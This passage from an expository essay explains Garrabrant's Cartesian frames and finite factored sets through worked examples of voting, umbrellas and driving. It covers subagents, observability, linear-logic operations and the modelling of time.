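| say "prime" without thinking | right, cool | wrong, cool |
| say "not prime" without thinking | wrong, cool | right, cool |
| waste energy, say "prime" | right, hot | wrong, hot |
| waste energy, say "not prime" | wrong, hot | right, hot |

Each world also includes whether the number was prime. If we ignore the heat, the last two rows duplicate the two above them. The remaining four rows cover every combination of right and wrong answers, as the umbrella matrix covered every combination of carrying and leaving. The AI therefore observes whether the number is prime.

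With the heat included, it does not, because no option implements the policy "if the number is prime, say 'prime' without thinking, otherwise say 'not prime' without thinking". Such an option would have "right, cool" in both columns, but the AI cannot be right about every number without doing the computation. The AI has the same control over whether the answer is right in both descriptions, since the first row is always right and the second is always wrong.

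This makes observation depend on the level of description as well as on the agent and the fact observed. Garrabrant accepts this because he defines observing as being able to follow a conditional policy that looks, in each case, exactly like the corresponding unconditional one. The two policies are indistinguishable in a description that leaves out the agent's internal workings.

A description can be so detailed that every option leaves its own trace and no two rows agree in any column. Any option that matches a₀ in one column must then be a₀ itself, so it cannot match a different option a₁ in another column. An agent with at least two options therefore cannot observe any fact that varies between columns. If the worlds in the umbrella example recorded the state of the woman's brain, looking out of the window would probably not count as observing the rain.

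A coarser description does not always help. The snack eater observes nothing of interest at either level. The second player in the ultimatum game could no longer observe the offer when the cells recorded only payoffs, because no set of payoffs corresponds to the offer.

### Putting detail back

The opposite direction is harder, because a coarse world usually corresponds to several detailed ones. For the original driver, "late" can only mean h90, but "on time" could mean s60 or h40. Garrabrant lets the environment choose between them.

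His second functor comes from a frame instead of a function. Let C = (V, E, ·) be a frame over W whose options are the elements of V. The functor C° then sends a frame (B, F, ⋆) over V to the frame (B, F × E, ⋄) over W, where

b ⋄ (f, e) = (b ⋆ f) · e.

We first use b and f to find an element of V, and then use e to turn this element into a world in W. To refine a description, let E consist of all functions q : V → W that assign to each coarse world a detailed world that fits it. The driver has two such functions. One reads "on time" as s60 and the other reads it as h40. Her coarse frame becomes:

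| | light, s60 | heavy, s60 | light, h40 | heavy, h40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seaside | s60 | s60 | h40 | h40 |
| highway | s60 | h90 | h40 | h90 |

This does not recover the original frame, and in some columns the seaside option even leads to the highway. But if we coarsen the result again, we get the coarse frame with every column appearing twice, and the collapse removes the duplicates. Refining and then coarsening therefore returns the coarse frame, up to biextensional equivalence.

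Defining subagents requires this second functor, because V can also be the set of options of a larger agent. For example, someone with only a partial say over the driver's choice of road has a frame Z whose "worlds" are the three roads. No function can turn a road into a world with a travel time, because the time also depends on traffic and flooding. The environment of the frame D supplies this missing information, so D°(Z) is a frame over the original worlds. Garrabrant calls C a subagent of D if C ≃ D°(Z) for some Z.

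The driver who knew only two roads fits this definition. Let Z have the options "seaside" and "highway" and a single state. Then D°(Z) consists of the first two rows of D. Its four columns form two pairs of identical columns, and its collapse is C.

### Savage's small worlds

The statistician Leonard Savage faced a similar question about levels of detail in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). In his theory, an act is a function from states of the world to consequences. Frames have a similar structure. Garrabrant proves that every frame is biextensionally equivalent to a set of functions from environment states to worlds, one for each distinct option.

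Ideally, Savage's decision maker would consider the "grand world", which includes every relevant detail. In practice, people use a "small world" that merges many states and treats some consequences as final even though their value depends on what happens later. The small-worlds problem is to determine when a choice made in the small world matches the one the person would make in the grand world. *Cartesian Frames* connects its account of coarse and detailed worlds to this problem, which Savage and later the philosopher James Joyce discussed.

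Frames give an exact answer to part of this question. The functor p° maps the large matrix to the small one, and the result about control shows which guarantees are preserved. But the maps between the two descriptions do not determine which one the driver should use, and both are correct. If she considers only whether she arrives within the hour, the seaside road is always at least as good as the highway. If she cares about minutes, she may prefer the highway, which takes 45 minutes on average if traffic is heavy one day in ten.

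Savage's deeper worry came from noticing that preferences in a small world could satisfy all his axioms and still yield probabilities that disagree with those of the grand world. Frames have no probabilities or preferences, so they cannot be used to detect or resolve such a disagreement.

### What Chu spaces supply

The morphisms, the dual and the collapse existed before Garrabrant defined Cartesian frames. Michael Barr published the underlying construction in 1979 in a book on category theory, the study of objects through the maps between them, and his student Po-Hsiang Chu worked it out in an appendix. The computer scientist Vaughan Pratt later developed the special case that became known as Chu spaces. He defines a Chu space over an alphabet Σ as a set A of points, a set X of states and a matrix r : A × X → Σ. If we read points as options, states as states of the environment and letters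 as possible worlds, this is the definition of a Cartesian frame.

Pratt stresses that the alphabet is a bare set, with no structure except what people read into it. The set W is equally bare, which suits a theory meant to avoid starting with a list of variables. The most familiar alphabet is {0, 1}. Any set S of worlds turns a Cartesian frame into a Chu space over this alphabet if we replace each cell with 1 when its world is in S and with 0 otherwise. The agent can ensure S exactly when some row contains only 1s. *Information Transfer across Chu Spaces* treats two-valued Chu spaces as models for a logical language that describes both points and states, and determines exactly which information passes along the maps between these spaces.

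Because frames are Chu spaces, the frames over W and their morphisms form a category, Chu(W), about which theorems are already known. Garrabrant can also combine frames using existing operations on Chu spaces. These operations correspond to the connectives of linear logic, which treats premises as resources that a proof uses up and for which Chu spaces provide a semantics. One operation turns the morphisms from C to D into the options of a new frame.

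Garrabrant could also restate his own notions, such as ensuring, in this language. For a set S of worlds, let 1_S be the frame with a single option and, for each world in S, one state that produces that world. A morphism from 1_S to C picks an option in C and maps each state of C's environment to the world that results, which must be in S. Such a morphism therefore exists exactly when C's agent can ensure S.

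## A team and its players: joining and splitting agents

*Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames*, the seventh post in Garrabrant's 2020 sequence, uses a vote to show how agents combine. Jack, Kate and Luke vote simultaneously on whether to have a party. Let X, Y and Z be the sets of votes open to Jack, Kate and Luke, each consisting of "for" and "against". Let f(x, y, z) be the resulting world, named by the initials of those who vote for the party. In world jl, for example, Jack and Luke vote for it and Kate votes against.

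If Jack and Kate act as a team, they choose a pair of votes and Luke's vote is their environment. The team's frame T sets X × Y against Z:

| | Luke for | Luke against |
|---|---|---|
| both for | jkl | jk |
| only Jack for | jl | j |
| only Kate for | kl | k |
| neither for | l | none |

Jack's own frame J sets X against Y × Z, so Kate's vote now belongs to the environment:

| | Kate and Luke for | only Kate for | only Luke for | neither for |
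|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack for | jkl | jk | jl | j |
| Jack against | kl | k | l | none |

Both matrices contain the same eight worlds and come from the same function. They differ only in whether we count Kate as part of the agent or part of the environment. If the majority decides, the team controls whether there is a party, because Jack and Kate can together outvote Luke. Jack alone can neither ensure a party nor prevent one.

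### Two definitions of a subagent

Jack is part of the team, and the definition of a subagent from the driver's example covers him. It asks for a frame M whose "worlds" are the team's options, such that J ≃ T°(M). Jack's votes are the rows of M and Kate's are the columns:

| | Kate for | Kate against |
|---|---|---|
| Jack for | both for | only Jack for |
| Jack against | only Kate for | neither for |

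The frame T combines each of these options with Luke's vote to give a world. The columns of T°(M) are pairs of Kate's vote and Luke's vote, so J is exactly T°(M). Garrabrant calls this the currying definition, after the standard technique of giving a function its arguments one at a time. *Subagents of Cartesian Frames* explains it with a football player, whose "world" is the team and whose environment is the other players.

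The other definition uses only morphisms, the pairs of maps that fit one frame into another. Let ⊥ be the frame with one option for each world and a single state, so that its agent picks the world outright. Then C is a subagent of D if every morphism from C to ⊥ is a morphism from C to D followed by one from D to ⊥.

A morphism from C to ⊥ sends the single state of ⊥ to some state e of C, and the adjointness condition then forces it to send each option a to the world a · e, so choosing the morphism amounts to choosing a column of C. The definition therefore requires that for each column e of C there is a morphism (g, h) from C to D and a column f of D with h(f) = e. Every situation the smaller agent might face then consists of a way of fitting it into the larger agent, plus a situation the larger agent might face.

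Suppose Kate votes for the party and Luke votes against it. The required morphism sends each of Jack's votes x to the pair (x, for), and each of Luke's votes z to the state (for, z) of Jack's environment. It therefore sends Luke's vote against to (for, against), which is the column we wanted. The other morphism from J to T covers the case where Kate votes against. Applying each of these two morphisms to each of Luke's two votes gives all four of Jack's columns.

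*Cartesian Frames* proves that the two definitions are equivalent. To derive the currying definition from the morphism definition, take all the morphisms from C to D as the states of M, and let option a and morphism (g, h) produce the option g(a) of D. Each column of D°(M) then corresponds to a morphism (g, h) and a state f of D. Its entry in row a is g(a) ⋆ f, which equals a · h(f) by adjointness, so the column is a copy of column h(f) of C. By assumption, every column of C appears in this way, so C and D°(M) differ only by duplicate columns.

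Conversely, suppose we have M. Each state m of M gives a morphism from D°(M) to D, which sends an option a to the entry of M in row a and column m, and sends a state f of D to the pair (m, f). Together these morphisms reach every column of D°(M), and the equivalence with C carries them over to C.

If C has at least one state, then by definition there is at least one morphism from C to D, so the larger agent can ensure everything its subagent can. But the existence of a morphism is not enough to make C a subagent, because the morphism may not reach every column of C. In the handshake example, there is a morphism from the larger frame to the smaller one, but it reaches only the column in which the environment declines, so an agent who might shake hands is not a subagent of one who never will.

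### Fewer options or a share in them

Suppose Jack and Kate promise each other to vote alike. This deletes the two middle rows of T and keeps both columns. Garrabrant calls the result an additive subagent of the team. In general, C is an additive subagent of D if, up to equivalence, they have the same states and C's options are a subset of D's. The driver who knew only two roads was an additive subagent of the driver who knew three.

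Jack is a multiplicative subagent of the team. This means that, up to equivalence, some function on X × Y × Z gives the smaller agent's frame when the agent chooses from X and the environment from Y × Z, and the larger agent's frame when the agent chooses from X × Y and the environment from Z. Jack's membership does not rule out any of the team's four options, but he chooses only his half of each one.

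The same difference appears in the frame M. For an additive subagent we can choose an M with a single column, and for a multiplicative subagent we can choose one in which every option of the larger agent appears somewhere. It also appears in the morphism definitions in *Cartesian Frames Definitions*, where an additive subagent can use the same morphism into the larger agent, up to homotopy, whatever state it faces. Jack needs two morphisms, because the option his vote contributes to depends on Kate.

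Many subagents are of neither type. Suppose Kate votes after Jack, and they have agreed that at least one of them will vote for the party. If Jack votes against, Kate has to vote for it, but otherwise she may vote as she likes. The frame M is now:

| | Kate votes for | Kate votes against if she may |
|---|---|---|
| Jack for | both for | only Jack for |
| Jack against | only Kate for | only Kate for |

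Jack still faces four different columns once we include Luke's vote. Deleting rows from T leaves at most two different columns, so he is not an additive subagent of the team. He is not a multiplicative subagent either, because such a subagent reaches the same worlds as the larger agent, and Jack no longer reaches the worlds l and "none".

By the decomposition theorem in *Cartesian Frames*, C is a subagent of D exactly when C is a multiplicative subagent of some additive subagent D′ of D. To prove this, suppose C is a subagent of D, take an M with C ≃ D°(M), and let D′ consist of the rows of D that appear somewhere in M. D′ is an additive subagent of D because we only deleted rows. Every option of D′ appears in M, and D′°(M) is the same frame as D°(M), so C is a multiplicative subagent of D′. Conversely, composing the morphisms shows that a subagent of a subagent is a subagent. In the example,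 D′ is the team whose two members have promised that they will never both vote against the party, and Jack is one of them.

We can also describe Jack's place in the team from Luke's side. C is a sub-environment of D if D* is a subagent of C*, where the star swaps agent and environment. The environment of D is then part of the environment of C. For multiplicative subagents, the two descriptions are equivalent. If C is X against Y × Z and D is X × Y against Z, then D* is Z against X × Y and C* is Y × Z against X, which is the same pattern with X and Z exchanged. So Jack belongs to the team of Jack and Kate exactly when Luke belongs to the team of Kate and Luke.

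Additive subagents have no such symmetry. When Jack and Kate promise to vote alike, Luke does not gain a partner or a vote.

### Four ways to redraw the boundary

Garrabrant's four constructions turn one frame into another by deleting rows or columns, or by moving part of a choice between the agent and the environment. Each has a version defined by a set or partition of worlds.

**Committing** to a set S keeps the rows that lie wholly inside S. If S is "Jack and Kate vote alike", the team's frame becomes:

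| | Luke for | Luke against |
|---|---|---|
| both for | jkl | jk |
| neither for | l | none |

An agent can also commit to avoiding the rows wholly inside S, which differs from committing to the complement of S. For example, let S be "at least two people vote for the party". Avoiding the rows wholly inside S removes only "both for" and leaves three options. Committing to the complement leaves only "neither for", because the two middle rows each contain some outcomes in S and some outside it.

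**Assuming** S does the same to columns. If we assume that Luke votes against, the team keeps four options and faces one state:

| | Luke against |
|---|---|
| both for | jk |
| only Jack for | j |
| only Kate for | k |
| neither for | none |

**Externalizing** gives part of the agent's choice to the environment. We first sort the options into groups. The environment then picks the group, and the agent keeps a policy that names one option from each group. If we sort the four options in the last matrix by Kate's vote, the remaining agent has 2 × 2 = 4 policies:

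| | Kate for | Kate against |
|---|---|---|
| Jack always for | jk | j |
| Jack always against | k | none |
| Jack copies Kate | jk | none |
| Jack opposes Kate | k | j |

This is the umbrella matrix with Kate's vote in place of the weather. The remaining agent is more capable than Jack in the original story, who has to vote without knowing what Kate does. A companion construction leaves the choice of group with the agent and gives the policy to the environment. Here, its rows are Kate's two votes and its columns are Jack's four policies. Both results are multiplicative subagents of the frame we started from, and as partners they make up that frame.

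**Internalizing** goes the other way, by sorting the states into groups and letting the agent choose the group. Suppose we still assume that Luke votes against, but start with Jack alone:

| | Kate for | Kate against |
|---|---|---|
| Jack for | jk | j |
| Jack against | k | none |

Internalizing Kate's vote gives the agent four pairs of votes and leaves the environment nothing to decide, so we recover the one-column matrix above. If we had left Luke's vote open, each group would contain two states, and the environment would have a policy for choosing between them. Luke would then have four policies, including "copy Kate", instead of two votes. Moving a vote across the boundary in this way can let the players who remain on the original side react to it.

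### Five ways to combine two frames

The constructions above use one frame, but Garrabrant also borrows five operations from linear logic that combine two frames, C = (A, E, ·) and D = (B, F, ⋆). In the table, A ⊔ B is the disjoint union of A and B, which contains every member of both sets, with any shared member included twice, and hom(C, D) is the set of morphisms from C to D.

| Operation | Options | States | Plain reading |
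|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, C ⊕ D | A ⊔ B | E × F | the agent chooses which of two roles to play |
| Product, C & D | A × B | E ⊔ F | the environment chooses the role |
| Tensor, C ⊗ D | A × B | hom(C, D*) | the agent plays both roles at once |
| Par, C ⅋ D | hom(C*, D) | E × F | the environments of C and D form a team |
| Lollipop, C ⊸ D | hom(C, D) | A × F | D with a hole the shape of C |

*Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames* illustrates the sum, product and tensor with a mining robot and a drilling robot that an AI supervisor can override. In the sum, the supervisor chooses which robot to take over and what that robot does, while the other keeps running by itself. A state of the sum is a pair because it has to specify what happens whichever robot the supervisor picks. In the product, something in the supervisor's environment, such as a human operator, decides which robot the supervisor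 gets, so the supervisor needs a plan for each. The four-row umbrella matrix is the product of a rainy-day frame and a sunny-day frame, each with the options of carrying or leaving the umbrella.

In the tensor, the supervisor directs both robots, so the options are pairs (a, b). A state of the team's environment must include a function h from B to E, which turns each of Kate's votes into a complete state of Jack's environment. It must also include a function g from A to F, which turns each of Jack's votes into a complete state of Kate's environment. The two functions must give the same world for every pair of votes, so a · h(b) = b ⋆ g(a). This is the condition for (g, h) to be a morphism from C to D*.

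For Jack and Kate, there are 16 candidates for g and 16 for h, which makes 256 pairs. Only two of these pairs are morphisms, one for each of Luke's votes. If K and L are Kate's and Luke's frames, then J ⊗ K is the team's frame T, and T is also L*, up to the names of options and states.

A tensor makes sense only if the two agents do not overlap. In J ⊗ J, one copy of Jack could vote for the party while the other votes against it. No world fits both votes, so the tensor has options but no states. The same happens whenever one agent can ensure a set of worlds that the other can prevent.

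Par is much harder to picture, and Garrabrant expected to use it rarely. It equals (C* ⊗ D*)*, so we swap agent and environment in each frame, form a team and swap back. J ⅋ K has no options, because Luke's vote belongs to both environments, so swapping gives two teams that each include Luke, and these cannot be combined. Par is useful only if the two agents together cover everything that varies. For example, the team of Jack and Kate has the frame L* and the team of Kate and Luke has the frame J*. Their par is (L ⊗ J)*, which is K, the frame of the member they share.

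The lollipop operation, C ⊸ D, equals (C ⊗ D*)*. Its options are the ways of fitting C's agent into D, and each state of its environment combines an environment state of D with an option of C. When C is Jack's frame J and D is the team's frame T, J ⊸ T represents the team with Jack's place left open, and it is again Kate's frame. There are two morphisms from J to T, one for each of Kate's possible votes, and the environment consists of Jack's and Luke's votes.

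A commenter on the post hoped to use lollipop to model a role in an organisation that any compatible person could fill. But they could get only a hole in one specific frame, and attempts to compose roles seemed to end in contradictions. The example has the same limitation, since T has to be complete before we can cut Jack out of it.

Two of the four constructions are also special cases of these operations. The frame 1_S represents a powerless agent whose environment can produce any world in S. Adding this agent to a team guarantees that the world will be in S but contributes no options, and 1_S ⊗ C is what we get from C by assuming S. The frame 1_S ⊸ C has one option for each morphism from 1_S to C. These morphisms correspond to the rows of C that ensure S, so 1_S ⊸ C is what we get from C by committing to S.

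### States that nobody intended

J ⊗ K had the right environment because the worlds recorded every vote. Now suppose that they record only whether there is a party, with the majority deciding as before. Jack's frame collapses to three columns, in which there is never a party, there is a party exactly if he votes for it, and there is always a party. Kate's frame collapses to the same matrix. A state of the tensor is now any rule for turning their two votes into an outcome that looks like one of these columns to each of them. There are six such rules:

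| | never | Luke against | Jack decides | Kate decides | Luke for | always |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| both for | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| only Jack for | no | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| only Kate for | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| neither for | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

The set Z has only two members, which correspond to the columns named after Luke's votes. The other four columns would be correct if a coin flip decided whether to follow the majority or to make one of the three voters a dictator. Jack and Kate each have the same frame under that procedure as under a simple majority vote. The tensor is computed from these two frames alone, so it includes every environment compatible with both.

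Under majority rule, Jack and Kate together control whether there is a party. In the tensor, the extra columns leave them controlling nothing, because "both for" does not produce a party in the column "never" and "neither for" does not prevent one in the column "always". So making the worlds coarser before forming a team can give a different result from doing so afterwards. With sums and products, the order does not matter.

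A sub-tensor is a tensor with some of its columns deleted. Garrabrant allows a deletion only if we can still recover each player's frame, up to equivalence, by moving the other player back into the environment. The two columns for Luke's votes meet this condition. If we move Kate into the environment, each of Jack's three columns appears at least once, and the same holds for Kate if we move Jack.

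However, 40 of the 64 possible sets of columns pass the test, so it does not identify the right team. One of these sets consists of "Jack decides" and "Kate decides", which would describe a vote in which Luke has no influence. Someone who knows the rules of the vote has to choose the columns.

Sums have the same problem. Assume again that Luke votes against, and split Jack into one agent committed to voting for the party and another committed to voting against it. Their sum ought to be Jack, but it contains two extra columns:

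| | Kate for | Kate against | Kate copies Jack | Kate opposes Jack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack for | jk | j | jk | j |
| Jack against | k | none | none | k |

Kate can't see Jack's vote, so she can't follow the last two policies. A sub-sum can delete such columns, provided that each of the two committed Jacks still has his original frame. Here 7 of the 16 sets of columns can be kept under this condition, including the set that contains only the two policies Kate can't follow.

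These repaired operations give further definitions of the two types of subagent. C is an additive subagent of D exactly when D is equivalent to a sub-sum of C and some other frame. C is a multiplicative subagent of D exactly when D is equivalent to a sub-tensor of C and some other frame.

### What a team would choose

We can use the calculus to work out what a group can do from how its members' options combine, but not what it is likely to do or ought to do, because frames have no probabilities or utilities. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two prisoners does better by confessing, whatever the other does, although both do better if both stay silent than if both confess. "Both stay silent" is one of their team's four options, but the frame doesn't show that each prisoner has a reason to confess instead.

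The theory also has no test for whether a group is usefully seen as one agent. Jack and Kate form a team in this theory even if they have never met and want opposite things, and so would Jack and a coin. Rohin Shah's warning that the framework does not find agents therefore applies to groups as well as individuals. To call Jack and Kate an agent in the ordinary sense, we would presumably need evidence that they coordinate their votes, but a frame lists only the votes they could cast.

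*Cartesian Frames* expresses the hope that the framework will help philosophers study group rationality. The framework supplies one thing such a study needs, an exact account of how a group's acts are made up of its members' acts. The voting example suggests that this account has to include the rules by which the members interact, because Jack's and Kate's separate frames do not determine whether the two of them together control the party.

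## Seeing today's weather before choosing tomorrow's option: observation and time in Cartesian frames

We can also treat one person at different times as a team of agents. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* interprets the set A as the agent before it chooses and a single element of A as the agent afterwards, so a frame represents only one decision, whereas most people act, learn something and then act again.

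Suppose a woman leaves home before dawn. She decides whether to take an umbrella, sees during the day whether it rains, and decides in the evening whether to walk to work tomorrow or take the bus. A world records all three facts, so urw means "umbrella, rain, walk" and nsb means "no umbrella, sun, bus". Her frame before dawn is:

| | rain | sun |
|---|---|---|
| umbrella, always walk | urw | usw |
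| umbrella, always bus | urb | usb |
| umbrella, walk only after rain | urw | usb |
| umbrella, walk only after sun | urb | usw |
| no umbrella, always walk | nrw | nsw |
| no umbrella, always bus | nrb | nsb |
| no umbrella, walk only after rain | nrw | nsb |
| no umbrella, walk only after sun | nrb | nsw |

She controls whether she takes the umbrella and whether she walks tomorrow. She does not observe the weather, even though she will see it before she decides about tomorrow. To observe it, she would need an option for every conditional policy, including "if it rains, take the umbrella and walk, otherwise leave it and walk", but no row contains both urw and nsw. She can use the weather to decide whether to walk tomorrow but not whether to take the umbrella, and observability requires that she be able to use it for both.

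### After the umbrella decision

*Cartesian Frames* suggests modelling a person before a commitment as an agent, and the same person afterwards as an additive subagent of that agent, with fewer options. If the woman takes the umbrella, we keep the top four rows. They contain every combination of walking and taking the bus, so she now observes the weather. She no longer controls whether she has the umbrella, because every remaining row includes it.

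This method requires us to know which decision she made. Garrabrant (2020), in *Time in Cartesian Frames*, leaves that open by externalizing the decision, which means handing it to the environment. The environment now settles both the umbrella and the weather, and the woman has a plan for each of the four cases. That gives 2⁴ = 16 rows, of which these are four:

| | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
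|---|---|---|---|---|
| always walk | urw | usw | nrw | nsw |
| always bus | urb | usb | nrb | nsb |
| walk only after rain | urw | usb | nrw | nsb |
| walk only if she took the umbrella | urw | usw | nrb | nsb |

In this frame she observes the weather and also whether she took the umbrella. She still controls whether she walks tomorrow.

### Eight definitions of observability

The umbrella example defined observability for one set of worlds at a time, by asking whether the agent has certain options. Garrabrant later compared eight definitions, all stated for a partition {S₁, …, Sₙ} of W. The agent of a frame C observes the partition if:

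| Definition | Condition |
|---|---|
| Subsets | the agent observes each Sᵢ in the original sense |
| Conditional policies | however we assign an option to each part, some single option always gives the same world as the option assigned to the part that results |
| Additive | C ≃ C₁ & … & Cₙ, where the worlds of each Cᵢ all lie in Sᵢ |
| Assuming | as above, where Cᵢ is C with only the columns inside Sᵢ |
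| Multiplicative | C ≃ C₁ ⊗ … ⊗ Cₙ, where the agent of each Cᵢ is powerless outside Sᵢ |
| Constructive multiplicative | as above, with a recipe for building each Cᵢ from C |
| Internalizing-externalizing | C is equivalent to the result of internalizing and then externalizing the partition in some frame |
| Constructive internalizing-externalizing | as above, starting from C itself |

An agent is powerless outside S if, in every column where at least one of its options leads outside S, all its options lead to the same outcome. The additive definition extends one from *Controllables and Observables, Revisited*, an earlier post in the sequence that also restates controllability in terms of morphisms.

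We can apply the assuming definition to the woman who has committed to the umbrella, whose frame has four rows, using the partition into rain and sun. Keeping only the rain column leaves a choice between urw and urb, and keeping only the sun column leaves a choice between usw and usb. The product of these two frames has 2 × 2 = 4 rows and two columns. It is the frame we started with, so she observes the weather.

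The multiplicative definition splits her into two people who act at once. One of them decides about tomorrow only if it rains:

| | rain | sun, walk | sun, bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| walk | urw | usw | usb |
| bus | urb | usw | usb |

Her partner has the same frame with rain and sun exchanged. The options of their tensor are the four pairs of plans. Of the 3² × 3² = 81 pairs of functions that might be states of the tensor's environment, only two give both partners the same world for every pair of plans. One corresponds to rain and the other to sun, and the tensor is again her four-row frame.

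The definitions also agree when the answer is no. Both constructions produce 16 rows when applied to the frame before dawn, which has only eight. The extra rows would let her take the umbrella in one kind of weather and leave it in the other.

Garrabrant proves that all eight definitions are equivalent if W is non-empty and the partition is finite. He expects many of them to extend to infinite partitions but does not pursue this. The internalizing-externalizing definitions include an exception for agents with no options, and a reader who checked the proofs found that the multiplicative definitions need one too.

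The equivalence connects two views of what learning is. In the additive definitions, the agent who handles rain is promised that it will rain, as if the sunny worlds did not exist. In the multiplicative definitions, she is promised only that her choices make no difference if the sun shines. Garrabrant calls the first view "updateful" and the second "updateless". For perfect observation, we can use either view.

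He prefers the updateless view because he thinks it handles imperfect observation better. If the woman relies on a forecast that is usually right, we can't delete the sunny worlds when it predicts rain. But we can still think of a subagent who acts on that prediction and has only a small effect on sunny worlds. This is a reasonable argument for a future theory, but frames don't include probabilities, so we can't use them to measure how small the effect is.

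The internalizing-externalizing definitions suggest a way to model time. Suppose we let the committed woman choose the weather as well, so that she picks one of four worlds. If we then return control of the weather to the environment, she can still make her other choice depend on it, so we get her four rows again. Garrabrant treats the passage of time as this second step, applied to decisions that really were the agent's.

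### Moments as partitions

In *Time in Cartesian Frames*, a world is a complete history, and a moment is a partition of W. Two worlds are in the same part if they agree up to that moment. Later partitions refine earlier ones, because histories that have diverged never merge. In the sequence T₀, T₁, …, Tₙ, the first partition has a single part containing every world, and the last puts each world in its own part.

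To find the agent at time T, we externalize T, which gives the frame External_T(C). This groups two options of the original frame together if they lead to the same part of T in every column. Garrabrant calls a partition V observable in C after time T if V is observable in External_T(C).

The woman's day has four moments. With eight worlds there are 256 sets to classify:

| Moment | What T distinguishes | Controllable sets | Observable sets |
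|---|---|---|---|
| Before dawn | nothing | 162 | 2 |
| After the umbrella decision | umbrella | 16 | 16 |
| After the day's weather | umbrella and weather | 16 | 16 |
| After the decision about tomorrow | everything | 0 | 256 |

Adding the weather to T doesn't change the numbers. All options that include the umbrella already agree about the umbrella and the weather in each column, so the groups stay the same. The weather became observable as soon as the umbrella decision, which could not depend on it, was no longer hers to make. Garrabrant uses "the agent at T" to mean the agent who persists from T onwards, and all the decisions this agent still has to make come after the weather. The result sounds odd if we picture the agent as the woman at that instant.

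In his own example, two players, Yosef and Zoe, write a three-digit binary number. Yosef chooses the first digit, Zoe the second, and Yosef the third. Yosef's frame has eight rows, like the woman's, but four columns, because Zoe can write 0, write 1, copy the first digit or reverse it. Once we externalize the first digit, Yosef has 16 rows and can observe the second digit.

Each later agent is a multiplicative subagent of every earlier one. The woman before dawn is therefore a team of the woman after the umbrella decision and a partner who chooses only the umbrella. Garrabrant suggests using such partners if we want to represent an agent as a series of separate moments, although he finds agents that persist through time more natural.

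Two lemmas describe how the lists change. The first is that an agent never gains controllable sets as time passes, because a team can ensure or prevent whatever any of its members can.

The other lemma is that an agent never loses observable sets. If the earlier agent can follow "if S, then this option, otherwise that one" for any two of its options, the later agent can do the same separately for each way the earlier decision might have gone.

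Before dawn, the set of worlds with an umbrella is controllable. After the umbrella decision, the environment settles whether she has one, and she can make her plan for tomorrow depend on it, so the set is observable. Garrabrant describes time as a "sort of ritual" in which an agent gives up control of the world and can condition on more of it in return. However, some sets stop being controllable without becoming observable. "She took the umbrella and will walk tomorrow" is controllable before dawn, but after the umbrella decision it is neither controllable nor observable.

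An updateful version of time is also possible, which eliminates worlds as time passes instead of distinguishing them. If it rains, we delete the sun column, and the woman's control can grow instead of shrinking. With only the rain column left, the woman before dawn could guarantee the single world urw, which she can't do with both columns. Garrabrant thought the updateless version was better motivated and developed only that one.

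He considered even this version provisional and wrote that there was much more to say about time. One alternative was to consider all pairs of partitions U and V where some subagent could choose U while observing V. The most detailed of these pairs would show how much an agent has to know before it can make a given choice, which he thought looked a lot like time.

He also hoped to unify the observability an agent gains over time with the kind it gains from a coarser description. A commenter on the post gave a reason to doubt this, using the example of the AI that observes whether a number is prime only if we ignore its temperature. They argued that externalizing part of the AI's decision can't produce the frame we get by ignoring the temperature.

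### The order has to come from outside

By 2021 Garrabrant had concluded that finite factored sets capture a meaningful notion of time, while the Cartesian frame paradigm "mostly fails at this goal". He wanted to derive time, but his Cartesian frame construction starts from partitions already arranged in a sequence.

We can't use the two lemmas to check whether that order is right, because they hold for any sequence of increasingly fine partitions. Suppose we place tomorrow's transport before today's weather, which is wrong because the woman chooses her transport in response to the weather. After the umbrella decision, we sort her options by umbrella and transport together. Each of her eight rows then forms its own group, since no two share both an umbrella decision and a rule for tomorrow. She is left with one policy, so she controls nothing and observes everything, including the weather,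 which this order places later. Her control has shrunk and her observations have grown, as the lemmas require, even though the order is wrong.

The fixed product A × E is responsible for this. Each element of A is a whole plan, so the umbrella decision and the rule for tomorrow form a single choice, and the frame itself doesn't separate an earlier part from a later one. The product is also why Garrabrant was dissatisfied with frames. He told Filan that a function is a relation that satisfies extra conditions, and that he wanted to describe a product in the same way.

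Garrabrant points out that a frame is in effect a factored set with two factors, one labelled the agent and the other the environment. Representing both an agent and its multiplicative subagent takes three factors. For the woman, these are the umbrella decision, her plan for tomorrow and the weather. A frame has only two factors, so it has to merge the umbrella decision with one of the others. It merges the decision with her plan before dawn and with the weather afterwards.

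## Four outcomes seen as two bits: factorizations, history and time

A finite factored set can have any number of factors, and none of them has to be an agent. The smallest interesting example has four elements, which we can write as 00, 01, 10 and 11. These labels make the elements look like pairs of bits, but we could also have used 0, 1, 2 and 3. We want to find the ways to express a set of four elements, with no other structure, as a product.

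Three partitions split the set into two pairs:

| Partition | Question | Parts |
|---|---|---|
| X | What is the first bit? | {00, 01} and {10, 11} |
| Y | What is the second bit? | {00, 10} and {01, 11} |
| Z | Do the bits match? | {00, 11} and {01, 10} |

Z is the XOR ("exclusive or") of the two bits, so it is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. If we read the elements as the numbers 0 to 3, X separates 0 and 1 from 2 and 3, Y separates even from odd, and Z separates 0 and 3 from 1 and 2.

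A factorization of a set S is a set B of partitions of S, called factors. Each factor must have more than one part, and for every choice of one part from each factor, exactly one element of S must lie in all the chosen parts. A finite factored set is a pair (S, B) in which S is finite and B is a factorization of S.

X and Y form a factorization because each pair of answers fits exactly one element. X and Z form another. For example, 10 is the only element whose first bit is 1 and whose bits differ. Y and Z form a third. The fourth has a single factor, which puts each element in its own part.

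There are no other factorizations. X, Y and Z can't all be factors together, because their answers can be combined in eight ways and the set has only four elements. For example, no element fits "first bit 0, second bit 0, bits differ". The question "are both bits 1?" can't be a factor in any factorization, because it splits the set into one element and three, and all parts of a factor must have the same size. The sizes must match because the elements of each part correspond to the ways of choosing one part from each of the other factors.

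A combination of answers can also fit too many elements. If we divide the numbers 0 to 4 into small (0 and 1) and large, and also into even and odd, both 2 and 4 are large and even.

### Sums and products

Garrabrant regards factorizations as the multiplicative counterpart of partitions. A partition of S is a set of non-empty subsets for which the natural map from their disjoint union to S is a one-to-one correspondence. A factorization is a set of non-trivial partitions of S, and the one-to-one correspondence is the natural map from S to their product. With the factors X and Y, this map sends 01 to the pair of parts {00, 01} and {01, 11}.

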